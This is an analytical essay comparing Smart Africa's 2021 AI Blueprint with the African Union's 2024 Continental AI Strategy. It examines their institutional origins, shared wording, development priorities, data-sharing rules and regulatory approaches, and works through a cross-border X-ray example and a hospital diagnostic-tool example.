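# Smart Africa's AI Blueprint and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy Compared

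## The two documents and the organisations behind them

In 2021, Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments with a secretariat in Kigali, Rwanda, published *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021), a guide for countries that wanted a national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). The guide drew lessons from countries that already had such strategies, proposed a five-part framework for new ones, and included a chapter on what African states could do together. In July 2024, ministers meeting in Accra, Ghana, endorsed the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), a policy for the whole continent.

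The African Union is a separate and larger body, with 55 member states. Most of them also belong to Smart Africa, and an official of the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, sits on Smart Africa's board. The Blueprint and the Continental Strategy therefore come from closely linked institutions, and at least one person worked on both documents.

### Smart Africa

The alliance dates from a summit in Kigali on 28–30 October 2013. Seven heads of state attended, from Rwanda, Uganda, Burkina Faso, Gabon, South Sudan, Kenya and Mali. They endorsed the Smart Africa Manifesto, a commitment to speed up development through affordable broadband and wider use of information and communication technology (ICT). The African Union's press release, *The 2013 TransformAfrica Summit*, describes the planned alliance as an arrangement between the AU Commission, the African Development Bank, the World Bank and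 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, alongside governments and companies.

Smart Africa's membership has grown steadily. The alliance had 24 member countries in February 2019, according to the African Union's *Press Conference of Smart Africa Secretariat* (2019), and 32 in May 2022, according to the Broadband Commission's *Smart Africa's Initiatives Towards Making Broadband Affordable in Africa*. *Smart Africa* (2025), a factsheet from the German government's development agency, GIZ, gives 40 for April 2025, and a later GIZ web page, *Accelerating Africa's digital economy*, gives 42 for July 2026. The Ghanaian Times' *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to speak at Pan African AI Summit* (2026) gives 31 for July 2026, but this is lower than the 2022 count and probably out of date.

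Rwanda and Smart Africa signed a host country agreement in January 2016 that settled the location of the organisation's headquarters, according to *Addis Ababa, 31 January 2016* (2016) on Paul Kagame's website. In a fuller agreement dated 10 November 2021, Smart Africa (2021) defined itself as a non-profit multilateral organisation with its own legal personality, open to any African state.

Under that agreement, the highest body is a board made up of the heads of state and government of the member countries, the secretary-general of the ITU, the AU commissioner responsible for digital affairs, and one representative of each company that pays for "platinum" membership. Only the states vote on the board. Below it, a steering committee made up mainly of ICT ministers prepares the board's agenda and recommends new projects. Each state and each platinum company has a vote on the committee.

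Smart Africa's finances help explain the companies' weight. Hamadoun Touré, who ran the secretariat until 2019, told The New Times in *How Smart Africa secured operational budget* that states paid nothing until 2017, when he persuaded them to accept a minimum of $50,000 a year. Platinum companies paid about $200,000, gold members $100,000, silver members $50,000 and start-ups $5,000. With 24 states and 41 corporate members, the alliance expected up to $4.5 million a year and held $1.5 million in reserve. If every state had paid only the minimum, their share would have been $1.2 million, so companies probably provided most of the budget at that time.

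Donors also pay for projects. Germany's current project runs from June 2024 to May 2027. GIZ helped the alliance obtain a $20 million World Bank grant for its digital academy, which trains policymakers, regulators and entrepreneurs.

Lacina Koné succeeded Touré as director general in 2019. He came from Qualicom, an IT integration firm operating in Mali and Côte d'Ivoire, according to The New Times. The director general heads the secretariat, proposes actions and a draft budget to the board, and attends its meetings without a vote. Koné still held the post in July 2026, when Smart Africa credited him, in a statement in the Ghanaian Times, with continental frameworks on digital identity, broadband and start-ups, and with a coordinated African approach to AI.

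### The African Union and Agenda 2063

The African Union is the continent's general political organisation. Heads of state meet in its Assembly and ministers in its Executive Council, while the AU Commission in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, does the daily work under a chairperson and several commissioners. The Union's website also lists specialised technical committees, where ministers meet by subject, and regional economic communities. The Union carries out much of its policy through these communities, which include ECOWAS in West Africa, SADC in the south and the East African Community. The commissioner for infrastructure and energy is responsible for digital affairs. Amani Abou-Zeid held that post when the Continental Strategy came out, and a notice from the African Union (2026) shows that Lerato Mataboge held it by February 2026.

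Agenda 2063 is the Union's fifty-year development plan, built around seven "aspirations", the first of which is a prosperous Africa based on inclusive growth and sustainable development. Both AI documents refer to it. In his foreword to the Blueprint, Koné presents responsible AI as a way to advance Agenda 2063 and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The Continental Strategy includes a table that matches uses of AI to the aspirations. These shared references are weak evidence that one text borrowed from the other, since an African policy document of these years could hardly leave Agenda 2063 out.

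### The formal ties between them

The oldest tie is a January 2014 decision of the AU Assembly, the Union's highest body. Most of the African Union's *Decision on the Report of Heads of State and Government Orientation Committee* (2014) concerns NEPAD, the Union's development programme, but one paragraph endorses the key outcomes of the Kigali summit, citing the Smart Africa Manifesto and the alliance as the framework for carrying it out. This decision supports Smart Africa's description of itself as endorsed by the African Union, which it used in its July 2026 statement. However, the heads of state approved a manifesto about ICT, seven years before the Blueprint existed, and their approval does not extend to everything the alliance has published since.

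Membership is the stronger tie between Smart Africa and the African Union. The 2021 agreement names two permanent members of Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the ITU, and allows both to be exempt from fees. The AU commissioner has a seat on the steering committee as well as the board. In the agreement, Smart Africa also committed to building a single digital market in harmony with other African institutions, above all the African Union.

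The African Union had a role in governing Smart Africa before the 2021 agreement. An ITU conference document from 2014 lists it on the alliance's governing board, alongside eight presidents. In February 2018 the Commission hosted the board and the steering committee at its headquarters, with Abou-Zeid as co-chair. She co-chaired again at a meeting in Kigali where members discussed a draft statute, according to *13th SteerCom of Smart Africa at the Transform Africa Summit, Kigali*, a report by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, greeted her as co-chair at the ninth board meeting, in a speech published on his website. The role carries some weight because, under the 2021 agreement, a co-chair's vote breaks ties in the steering committee, where the AU commissioner otherwise has no vote.

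Sources differ on how closely Smart Africa and the African Union are linked. The African Union's *AU Commission Hosts SMART Africa Board & Steering Committee* (2018) places Smart Africa inside the Presidential Infrastructure Championship Initiative, a scheme in which heads of state each sponsor infrastructure projects for the Union, which suggests that it is an AU programme. But the 2021 agreement indicates that Smart Africa is an independent organisation with its own board, budget and legal personality, and that the AU Commission is a member. The second reading is safer for anything after 2021.

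The two organisations have continued to cooperate on that basis. In November 2025 Smart Africa's board, which by then included 42 heads of state, set up the Africa AI Council, an advisory body. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a company-distributed statement, names the AU Commission, Smart Africa and the ITU as the institutions that selected the council's members.

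### How the Blueprint came about

Smart Africa works partly through "flagship" projects, and one member government volunteers to coordinate and promote each project. The Blueprint came out of South Africa's flagship, which covered innovation and AI. A working group of experts from member states, companies, international organisations and universities guided the drafting.

Stefano Sedola, Andrea Junior Pescino and Tira Greene, consultants at GFA Consulting, wrote the Blueprint. Eight people edited it: three academics at the University of Johannesburg, two staff from GIZ's FAIR Forward AI programme, two from Smart Africa's secretariat, and Alfred Mashishi, a South African official. Germany's development ministry supported the work.

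The Blueprint's acknowledgements name only three governments, those of South Africa, Rwanda and Uganda. They also list the African Union, NEPAD, the ITU, the World Bank, Intel, Microsoft, the telecoms firm Syniverse, the GSMA, the engineers' association IEEE, Carnegie Mellon University and several non-profit bodies. Three is a small number of African governments for a document with "Africa" in its title, even if the working group drew on more of them.

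Few African countries had an AI strategy at that point, so Sedola and colleagues took their examples largely from elsewhere, including Canada, Singapore, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. They describe Mauritius as one of the first African countries to adopt a strategy and count six others at various stages of preparing one.

Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, wrote the first of the Blueprint's two forewords, largely as a former chair of the African Union, an office South Africa held in 2020. He recalls announcing, when he took the chair, that the Union must set up an AI forum so that its members could discuss the subject "in uniformity". He also expects the Union to play a significant role in guiding the continent through digital change. He hardly mentions Smart Africa, and by "member-states" he seems to mean the African Union's.

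Koné's foreword is the one that states what the document is for. He names four intended outcomes:

- policies for strong and ethical AI across Africa;
- AI expertise and products "made in Africa for Africa";
- open data that researchers and firms can exchange across the continent, to encourage innovation and create markets;
- investment to bring AI to market.

He adds that the Blueprint is only a beginning and that the continent needs concrete projects.

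### How the Continental Strategy came about

The African Union's process began before the Blueprint was published and finished three years after its publication. In 2019, communication and ICT ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, as one of the Union's specialised technical committees. They asked AU member states to form a working group on AI. The group was to build on existing initiatives and study a common African position, a continent-wide framework for building skills and capacity, and a think tank to assess joint projects.

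In the African Union's own account, the next step came four years later, in November 2023, when the same committee met in Addis Ababa and approved a Conceptual Framework that defined the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its 44th session and told the AU Commission to speed up work on the full text. Online consultations followed in April 2024, covering the benefits of AI, its risks and ethical governance, African capabilities, and regional and international cooperation. The Executive Council adopted the finished strategy at its 45th session, in Accra on 18–19 July 2024.

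Abou-Zeid led the drafting, and Souhila Amazouz, a digital policy officer at the Commission, oversaw coordination of the technical team. A task force advised them. Its members came from the Commission's departments, the AU working group on AI, the regional economic communities, the UN Economic Commission for Africa and UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. UNESCO also gave technical support. It had its own interest in the result because its member states had adopted a global Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, which it was helping governments to apply.

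The Continental Strategy's acknowledgements list staff from five regional blocs, the African Union's human rights commission and police cooperation body, and the African Development Bank, plus three experts without a listed affiliation. They include no companies, although the April consultations were open to more than governments. The Blueprint was a project of one government, a donor and a consultancy, with industry taking part, whereas the Continental Strategy is largely the work of public institutions.

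### What passed between the two texts

In a survey of African countries' interest in AI, Sedola and colleagues note that an African Union working group "is also developing a unified continental strategy and vision on AI". They do not explain how their guide should relate to that strategy once it appears.

The Continental AI Strategy's reference to the Blueprint is just as brief. A background chapter lists earlier regional efforts and gives the Blueprint one bullet point, which attributes it to the Smart Africa Alliance "together with several partners" and names its five pillars: human capital, the path from laboratory to market, networking, infrastructure and regulation. The bullet point does not assess the Blueprint or state that the strategy built on it. The strategy does state in general terms that "previous initiatives" informed it, and some of the Blueprint's wording appears in its text.

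Neighbouring entries in that list include a 2018 African Development Bank report, a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and a 2021 report from the Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and the agency's panel on emerging technologies. The AUDA-NEPAD report is easy to confuse with the Blueprint because it came out in the same year under the title *AI for Africa*.

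Olivier Gakwaya, then Smart Africa's project manager for emerging technologies, helped edit the Blueprint. The AU Commission also thanks him, as Smart Africa's representative, for substantive contributions to the Continental Strategy. His work on both documents connects them more firmly than the citations do, although the acknowledgement does not show how much of the Blueprint he carried over into the Strategy.

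### Legal standing

The Blueprint is guidance, and neither document is a treaty. In the Blueprint, Sedola and colleagues offer lessons, a framework and recommendations, and they warn that no single plan suits every African country. Smart Africa would have little power to impose one anyway, because its 2021 agreement forbids it to interfere in its members' domestic affairs and leaves states sovereign over how they apply even the board's decisions.

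The Continental Strategy has more political authority than the Blueprint because the Executive Council adopted it on behalf of the whole Union. Its effect still depends on member states, to which the African Union assigns the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for "domesticating" the strategy, which means turning it into national AI strategies and carrying those out. States join the Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, a treaty, by signing and ratifying it, but they have made no comparable commitment to follow the Continental Strategy.

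The African Union plans instead to monitor and compare countries, using an index of each one's readiness for AI and a public dashboard of progress. Implementation runs from 2025 to 2030, with a midterm review in 2027. By the Union's count in 2024, six of its 55 members had a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

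## Development priorities the two documents share

The two documents set out much the same tasks for a government drafting a national AI strategy: training people, gathering data, building computing capacity, helping start-ups and writing rules. They differ more on who should pay and what African countries should build together.

### Pillars and focus areas

Sedola and colleagues group policies by type. Their human capital pillar covers schooling, vocational training and forecasts of the skills employers will need. "From lab to market" covers research, business growth and more efficient public services. Networking covers collaboration between public and private bodies, along with efforts to attract foreign talent and firms. Infrastructure includes telecoms and data collection, and regulation includes ethical guidelines and technical standards.

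The African Union groups its priorities mostly by purpose. The Continental Strategy's executive summary lists fifteen action areas and five focus areas: harnessing the benefits of AI, addressing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating within and beyond Africa, and stimulating investment. The main text lists a sixth focus area, an inclusive governance and regulatory framework, which the summary treats as an action area. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated May, has the same mismatch, but its summary lists only fourteen action areas. By July, the drafters had added the fifteenth, on the integrity of information and people's ability to judge what they read online, to the summary.

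The table below matches the two schemes approximately.

| Blueprint pillar | Nearest focus area in the Continental Strategy | Action areas |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Building capabilities | Skills and talent; media and information literacy |
| From lab to market | Building capabilities; harnessing benefits | Research and innovation; start-ups; public-sector adoption; private-sector adoption |
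| Networking | Cooperation | Regional cooperation; partnerships outside Africa; participation in global AI governance |
| Infrastructure | Building capabilities | Datasets and computing |
| Regulation | Addressing risks; governance | Governance and regulation; ethical principles; safety and security standards |
| No pillar, but a chapter on sectors | Harnessing benefits | AI in priority sectors |
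| No pillar, but recommendations on funding | Stimulating investment | Public and private investment |

The two documents match least closely on networking. In the AI Blueprint, it mainly means ties among a country's own ministries, firms and universities, while in the Continental AI Strategy it means cooperation between states and a stronger African voice in global talks.

The overlap in headings is poor evidence that one document borrowed from the other. The African Union reports that 67 countries wrote AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, and that most dealt with business capability, competitiveness, research and skills. Any new strategy would probably have covered the same topics.

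### Shared wording

Several passages in the two documents match almost word for word, which is better evidence than the headings. All of these passages were already in the May 2024 draft.

| Subject | Blueprint, 2021 | Draft, May 2024 | Continental Strategy, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School curricula | "could increase the skills necessary for future study of AI" | "could increase the skills necessary for the future study of AI" | Same as the draft |
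| E-learning | "Widely available and resource-efficient formats, such as e-learning" | Identical | Identical |
| Incubators | "spin-offs from AI research and test their market-readiness" | "spin-offs from AI research and test their market readiness" | "spin-offs from AI research towards market readiness and retain talents and startups" |
| Research funding | "funding schemes can support more target-oriented research projects" | Identical | Identical |
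| Local data | "locally produced to effectively address local problems" | "locally produced to address local problems effectively" | Same as the draft |

The passages on curricula also give the same examples of what to teach, in the same order, including the odd phrase "utilization of basic open source or robotics". Two teams are unlikely to have written that phrase independently, so either the Strategy's passages come from the Blueprint or both documents drew on a third text. The Blueprint seems the likelier source, since the African Union lists it among earlier initiatives and Olivier Gakwaya worked on both documents. But the African Union cites no source for these passages, and the wording alone doesn't show who copied them.

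The May 2024 draft of the Continental AI Strategy already contained the passages, and its sentence on incubators still followed the Blueprint's version. Between May and July, an editor reworded that sentence and added the point about retaining talent, so the final text is less like the Blueprint than the draft was.

This reuse does not show that Smart Africa and the AU Commission coordinated their policies. The shared sentences offer general advice that few governments would dispute, and the Blueprint's most specific proposal, a pan-African cloud, is missing from the Strategy. The Strategy also uses some of the shared wording for a different purpose. The Blueprint recommends e-learning for retraining large numbers of young people for jobs in AI, while the Strategy recommends it for raising public awareness.

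### Sectors

Both documents prioritize agriculture, health, education and climate change. The African Union ranks the first three highest, reasoning that African economies are largely agrarian and that health and education are prominent in Agenda 2063 and the Sustainable Development Goals. It adds climate change because of droughts, wildfires and cyclones, citing an estimate that weather and water hazards directly affected more than 110 million Africans in 2022 and caused over $8.5 billion in damage.

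Sedola and colleagues make their case largely through existing products:

- In agriculture, they describe an app in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh that told farmers when to sow and, by their account, raised average yields per hectare by 30%.
- In education, they cite M-Shule, a Kenyan service that tracks pupils' performance and sends them personalised lessons by text message.
- In health, they cite Babyl, a Rwandan provider that used AI to give medical advice and organise appointments.

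Their chapter on climate is much thinner. It consists mostly of pointers to international networks and to Microsoft's grants for environmental AI.

The African Union names few products and concentrates on institutions. It recommends designating a centre of excellence for each of the four sectors to study uses of AI and build a knowledge base that other countries can use. These centres would help a ministry that does not know what its neighbours have tried, but the recommendation leaves the choice of projects to later work.

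Beyond these four sectors, the priorities diverge. Sedola and colleagues add chapters on financial services and on energy and transport. They expect AI to help banks detect fraud and allocate credit, and to help power companies predict demand and run small local grids. But the finance chapter is weak on evidence. Its three African examples are a bank's payment app, a digital bank and a supplier of banking software, and none of the descriptions mentions any use of AI.

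The Continental AI Strategy discusses energy mainly as a need of data centres, and it has no separate plan for finance or transport. It adds culture, and peace and security, to its priorities. The summary lists culture as a core sector, and the strategic objectives include regional peace and security, but the chapter on priority sectors has no section on either. Proposals elsewhere in the document would support AI in African languages, protect cultural heritage and study the military uses of AI. The May draft also named culture among the "high-impact sectors" at the start of its chapter on benefits, but the final version dropped it from that list.

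### Money, data and computing

Both documents use economic forecasts to argue for spending, though these are now useful mainly as a record of what the writers believed. Smart Africa's AI Blueprint (Sedola et al., 2021) cites a forecast by Accenture, a consultancy, that AI could double a country's growth rate by 2035. It also cites a World Economic Forum forecast that automation would displace 75 million jobs by 2022 while 133 million new ones emerged. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy repeats the forecast of doubled growth but attributes it to PwC, another consultancy.

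The Continental AI Strategy also cites a PwC estimate that AI might be worth as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa, which it equates with 6% of the continent's GDP. But the Strategy elsewhere puts the combined GDP of AU member states at about $3.4 trillion, and $1.5 trillion would be 44% of that. For generative AI, it assumes that Africa might capture 5% of a global estimate from McKinsey, or $110 billion to $220 billion a year. It gives no basis for the 5% and acknowledges that evidence on AI's economic effect in Africa is lacking.

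Sedola and colleagues openly encourage foreign funding. Their recommendations on regional cooperation aim to "attract global investment", and they propose joint regional investment funds involving governments, industry and donors. They name the World Bank, the European Commission and GIZ as donors to approach. By their figures, African start-ups of all kinds raised $2.02 billion in venture capital in 2019, up 74% in a year but still small by American standards. They also want AI made "for Africa by Africa" and warn against dependence on international platform monopolies, but they do not explain how countries should keep control of foreign-financed projects.

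By contrast, the African Union's Continental AI Strategy says that AI development "should primarily rely on and depend on investment by African governments" and African companies, so that the continent has AI capabilities under its own control. But it also describes the African private sector's current contribution as insignificant. It proposes to seek money from foreign governments, development funds, philanthropies and global companies, partly for a regional AI fund, and to hold two forums on financing between 2025 and 2030. These positions are compatible if outside money is meant to fill a gap while African investment grows, but the Strategy sets no target for the African share and no date for reaching it.

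The plans for computing differ more. Sedola and colleagues propose a federated cloud, in which countries would link their data centres and share storage and processing power while each kept its own facilities. Work would start with an inventory of existing capacity to show what further equipment and software the system needed. Universities, companies and public bodies could use the shared service under common rules of access. The proposal is more an outline than a plan, because it gives no cost, host institution or timetable, but it describes a system that countries could build.

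The African Union describes the shortage in more detail. Africa had 1.8% of the world's larger data centres in 2023, and existing centres met only about 10% of the continent's demand. The Strategy's text calls investment in computing important, but its list of actions is more modest. The actions are mainly data policies, studies of what infrastructure AI needs, forums to encourage investors, and regional pools of data that developers in several countries could use. Elsewhere, the Strategy proposes toolkits on investment and on support for start-ups. The May draft went further, with an action to "invest in the development of digital and data infrastructure", including cloud computing and data centres, but the final list omits that action.

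### Sharing data across a border

To see how the two approaches would work in practice, suppose the health ministry of the Republic of the Congo wants to combine its chest X-rays with those of neighbouring Angola and Cameroon to train a system that detects lung disease. No single country has enough well-labelled images, and a system trained on patients outside Africa may work badly on African patients.

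Under the Blueprint, each of the three countries would first need a data protection law. Sedola and colleagues urge every African state without one to make it a priority. The countries would then adopt a common data protection regulation, so that hospitals in Brazzaville and Luanda followed the same rules. Hospitals would remove names and other identifying details from the images before sharing them, and the federated cloud could then store the images.

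Even then, limits on reusing personal data would remain an obstacle. Sedola and colleagues note that an organisation may reuse such data for AI only if the new purpose is similar to the original one, and the hospitals took these X-rays to treat patients. The Blueprint also does not specify who would adopt the common regulation, which Smart Africa could not impose.

The Continental Strategy proposes a different legal route for the ministry, "a regional instrument to guide data sharing" and cross-border transfers for AI, in line with the African Union's Data Policy Framework and the Malabo Convention. The framework is guidance, while the Convention is the Union's treaty on cybersecurity, electronic transactions and personal data. The treaty requires states that join to set up data protection authorities and ensure that data are handled securely, according to Digital Watch's *African Union adopts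 Malabo Convention*. Because the proposed instrument would only "guide" transfers, any binding rules would probably have to come from the Convention or national law.

That is a problem for the three neighbours. An African Union (2024) status list dated 8 July 2024 shows that Angola and the Congo had ratified the Convention, while Cameroon had signed but not ratified it. Angola and the Congo therefore shared treaty obligations on which to build an agreement, but the ministry would have had to negotiate separately with Cameroon or leave out Cameroon's images.

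Most African states are in Cameroon's position. The AU Assembly adopted the Convention in 2014, but it needed fifteen ratifications to take effect. Mauritania became the fifteenth state to ratify in May 2023, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023), and the treaty entered into force on 8 June. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) reports that only 16 of the Union's 55 member states had ratified by October 2025. The Youth Democracy Cohort, which argues for ratification, gives a figure of 20 for 2026, which would still leave 35 states outside. Naliaka's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (2026) reports that Kenya had still not ratified in September 2026 and that campaigners were pressing it to do so.

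Chatham House attributes the slow uptake largely to the treaty's design. The treaty combines three subjects in one text, whereas African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, and their definitions of cybercrime differ. A government that is content with only two of the three parts must still accept all three. The treaty's age is another difficulty, and Diallo argues in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention* that it needs continual updating.

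Farm data would be simpler to share. Photographs of diseased cassava roots, for example, would not be personal data if the Congo's agriculture ministry wanted to exchange them, and Sedola and colleagues point out that data protection principles do not apply to such data. They cite a collection of these images as a possible asset for the whole continent. Ministries would still need to agree on formats, labels and storage, but they could do so through the African Union's regional data pools without waiting for more ratifications.

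On 22 October 2026 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention announced that AU member states had validated a more specialised set of rules, a continental framework for governing health data (allAfrica, *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework*, 2026). The framework should guide countries in writing their own laws and support secure data sharing for disease surveillance and care. It still has to be finalised and go through the Union's policy process, so the Congolese ministry could not yet rely on it.

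## How they differ on ethics, risk and regulation

The two documents differ most clearly on when a government should make new rules for AI. The AI Blueprint treats legislation as a last resort. The Continental AI Strategy calls on African Union member states to build up laws and oversight bodies while AI is still spreading. Their underlying ethical principles are much closer than their policies.

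### Law as a last resort

Sedola and colleagues argue that too much regulation stifles innovation and leaves room for political abuse, while too little leaves consumers unprotected and unwilling to trust the technology. They would therefore allow a new regulation only to address a specific, identified concern that neither the market nor soft law can resolve. Soft law includes professional guidelines, codes of conduct, technical standards and best practices. These set expectations that a government cannot directly enforce, unlike hard law, which is binding and enforced by the state.

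They name three areas where hard law is probably the only option:

- copyright and patents, because AI systems are mostly software;
- a legal regime that encourages investment and technology transfer, protects intellectual property and requires accountability;
- laws on unfair competition, which depend on government agencies strong enough to enforce them.

This list is mostly about commerce. It protects people who build and sell AI but offers little to those harmed by it, apart from an accountability requirement that the Blueprint does not explain. But the Blueprint is less opposed to law than its three areas suggest. It includes liability and cybersecurity, along with data protection, among the matters that a legal framework must cover.

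Elsewhere they expected soft law to fill the gap for some years, because few governments were ready to regulate AI in the traditional way. They also warned that African parliaments would find it hard to draft and pass laws on such a new subject.

The first practical tool Smart Africa's Blueprint recommends is the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The Blueprint reports that Mauritius was using sandboxes to carry out its AI strategy. It also recommends technical standards and more African delegates on the committees that write them. The engineers' association IEEE had more than thirty AI standards finished or in preparation and was working with Smart Africa on a standards strategy for the continent.

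The remaining tool is government purchasing. A government that buys only ethical AI sets an example and gives companies a reason to comply. Sedola and colleagues point to ten British guidelines for such purchases. They value government procurement of AI at $9 trillion a year, which cannot be right. The African Union puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $67.9 billion for 2020, so the $9 trillion probably covers government purchases of every kind.

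### Ethical principles

The Blueprint's section on ethics begins with decisions by public authorities, which may rely on AI to allocate housing or social security benefits. A system trained on biased data can discriminate against whole groups. The Blueprint recommends that each country set out an ethical framework in its national strategy.

The Blueprint takes its firmest rules from a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. Under these rules, designers should make systems whose decisions people can explain, and humans should be accountable for how they use them. Audits and certification schemes should check that systems meet engineering and ethical standards, and machines should not make life-and-death decisions. The Blueprint does not define a life-and-death decision. The rule clearly covers an autonomous weapon, but it might or might not cover a program that ranks patients in an emergency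 ward.

A study of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that many shared principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy. The Blueprint argues that these shared words hide disagreement, because "fairness", "privacy" and "bias" mean different things in different places, and people's expectations also vary with their politics and income. Europeans and Americans dominate the councils that write AI ethics rules, so the rules may reflect a narrow set of views unless Africans take part.

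That is a good argument for African seats on those councils, but it is less useful to a minister deciding what fairness requires in one country. It is also somewhat at odds with the Blueprint's heavy reliance on international standards.

The Continental AI Strategy gives ministers a more definite starting point than the Blueprint. Its guiding principles require AI to respect international human rights law and the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty. States that joined the Charter have already accepted those rights as binding. The Strategy also invokes Ubuntu, which it describes as placing the community above individuality. It does not explain what should happen when the community's interests conflict with an individual's rights, for example when a public health programme would benefit from medical records that patients want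 to keep private.

### Four classes of risk

Sedola and colleagues cite a study which found that AI could help achieve 128 targets under the Sustainable Development Goals but hinder 58 others. They do not sort the possible harms into types. The African Union divides them into four classes:

- **Environmental risks:** carbon emissions from the electricity AI uses, demand for fresh water to cool data centres, and electronic waste.
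- **System-level risks:** bias, discrimination and misuse of personal data.
- **Structural risks:** job losses, wider gender gaps, unequal access to AI and threats to intellectual property.
- **Risks to African values:** disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance and the appropriation of indigenous knowledge.

The Blueprint treats copyright mainly as a protection for people who make AI software, while the Continental Strategy says that generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, may violate copyright by using other people's work.

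The four classes describe kinds of harm but don't rank them by severity. The African Union recommends "risk-based" regulation, which normally means stricter rules for more dangerous uses, but a regulator could not use these classes to tell which uses are more dangerous. For example, biased tools for recommending films and for granting bail would both fall under system-level risk.

The Continental AI Strategy has a separate section on safety and security. It defines a safe and secure system largely as one that keeps intruders out, prevents data breaches and fixes any that occur. It takes three groups of threats from a British government paper on generative AI: digital threats such as fraud and cyberattacks, threats to political systems from synthetic media, and physical threats as AI enters infrastructure and weapons. The strategy also warns that a military AI system could wrongly predict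 a conflict and prompt one side to raise its defences. The other side would respond in kind, which could help cause the conflict.

The Continental AI Strategy proposes a modest response to these military risks. The African Union would set up an expert group, support research and send more Africans to international negotiations. The Strategy summarises an earlier call by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) for humans to keep control over AI, but the Strategy's own recommendations include no such rule. The earlier Blueprint is stricter because it bans delegating life-and-death decisions to AI.

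### Instruments of oversight

The African Union would have governments begin with the laws they already have, including those on consumer protection, competition and personal data, and amend them where AI creates new harms. It then proposes several further instruments:

- risk-based regulations, with model laws that states can adapt;
- impact assessments before and after a system goes into use, for which UNESCO has developed a method;
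- independent national institutions that oversee AI, enforce standards and give people redress;
- public registers of the AI systems in use, showing whom they may affect, what incidents have occurred and how to complain;
- a regional AI Ethics Board to review large, novel systems that could significantly affect African societies.

The African Union's strategy also includes regulatory sandboxes and standards for public procurement, so it keeps much of the Blueprint's soft approach while adding oversight. The biggest addition is redress. An audit under the Blueprint might find that a system discriminates, but the Blueprint proposes no institution where the people affected could complain.

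The Ethics Board is the most ambitious of these proposals and the least clear. It would review "applications" from research groups, which suggests they would need permission before building a system. But the African Union does not say whether the board could reject an application, how large a system must be to need review, or whether foreign companies would have to apply. Unless states gave it legal powers, the board could probably only advise.

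### Buying a diagnostic tool

Suppose a public hospital in Lusaka, Zambia, wants to buy a foreign company's AI tool that looks for breast cancer in scans. The company trained it mostly on European patients. The table shows what the Zambian government would do if it followed each document.

| Stage | Following the Blueprint | Following the Continental Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Apply ethical procurement guidelines; look for certification | Apply procurement standards; assess the tool's likely impact; consider requiring approval as a medical device |
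| Trial | Offer a regulatory sandbox | Offer a regulatory sandbox |
| Routine use | Require explainable results and human accountability | Require explainable results; list the tool in a public register; assess its actual impact |
| After a missed cancer | Apply national liability rules | Record the incident; provide redress through an independent institution |

The most useful question for a buyer to ask would be whose scans the company used. Sedola and colleagues cite a report that only one of ten breast-imaging products disclosed the demographic make-up of its data. A procurement rule could make disclosure a condition of sale, at little cost to the government. But the rule would work only if the company wanted the contract enough to comply, and a single hospital may have little bargaining power.

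The African Union's approach relies less on the seller. An impact assessment could test the tool on Zambian women before doctors depended on it, and a second assessment could catch errors that appeared later. These checks need trained assessors and a working oversight body, which would be hard for a health system already short of staff to provide. The regional Ethics Board would probably not be involved, since the hospital is buying a finished product, not developing one.

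The Continental Strategy is also uneven on health. It mentions approval for medical AI in the governance chapter, as one of several gaps that national law "may" have, but not in the health section, which mostly promotes wider adoption, shared experience and awareness of risks. For schools, it recommends that countries validate AI systems before deploying them. A health ministry that read only the health section could miss the most important safeguard, approval before use.

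Since neither document binds Zambia, a patient whose cancer the tool missed would have to rely on Zambian law.

### Why the approaches differ

The simplest explanation for these differences is timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the Blueprint and before the Continental Strategy, which helps explain why generative AI is so prominent in the Strategy's treatment of disinformation, copyright and security. UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, probably too late for Sedola and colleagues to use it in the Blueprint.

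But timing does not explain the different attitudes to law. The ACHPR, the African Union body that monitors the African Charter, had called for binding rules as early as 25 February 2021. Its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), known as Resolution 473, called on states to work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework for AI that complied with the Charter, and asked the African Union to develop a regional regulatory framework.

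The resolution addresses many of the issues that the Continental Strategy would address three years later. It warns about deepfakes, disinformation and the use of AI in policing and elections. It urges states to make AI decisions easy for the people affected to understand, and to adapt imported systems to African needs. It goes further than the Strategy on human control, calling for all AI with far-reaching consequences for people to remain under "meaningful human control" and for this requirement to be codified as a human rights principle.

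Sedola and colleagues may not have seen the resolution, since the newest dated reference in the Blueprint appears to be from November 2020. But the ideas in it were older. The ACHPR cites its own 2015 comment, which required human control over machines that select human targets, and a 2018 statement to UN weapons talks in which African states called it "inhumane" to give up control to machines. Anyone drafting an African policy in 2020 could therefore have drawn on a rights-based approach to AI.

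The choice of drafters explains the difference better. The Blueprint, written by consultants with help from industry, recommends the kind of standards that IEEE produces. The Continental Strategy's treatment of rights, security and impact assessment matches the fields of its human rights, police and UNESCO contributors. This evidence is circumstantial, because neither document's acknowledgements show who wrote which passage, and there is no sign that companies asked for lighter rules.

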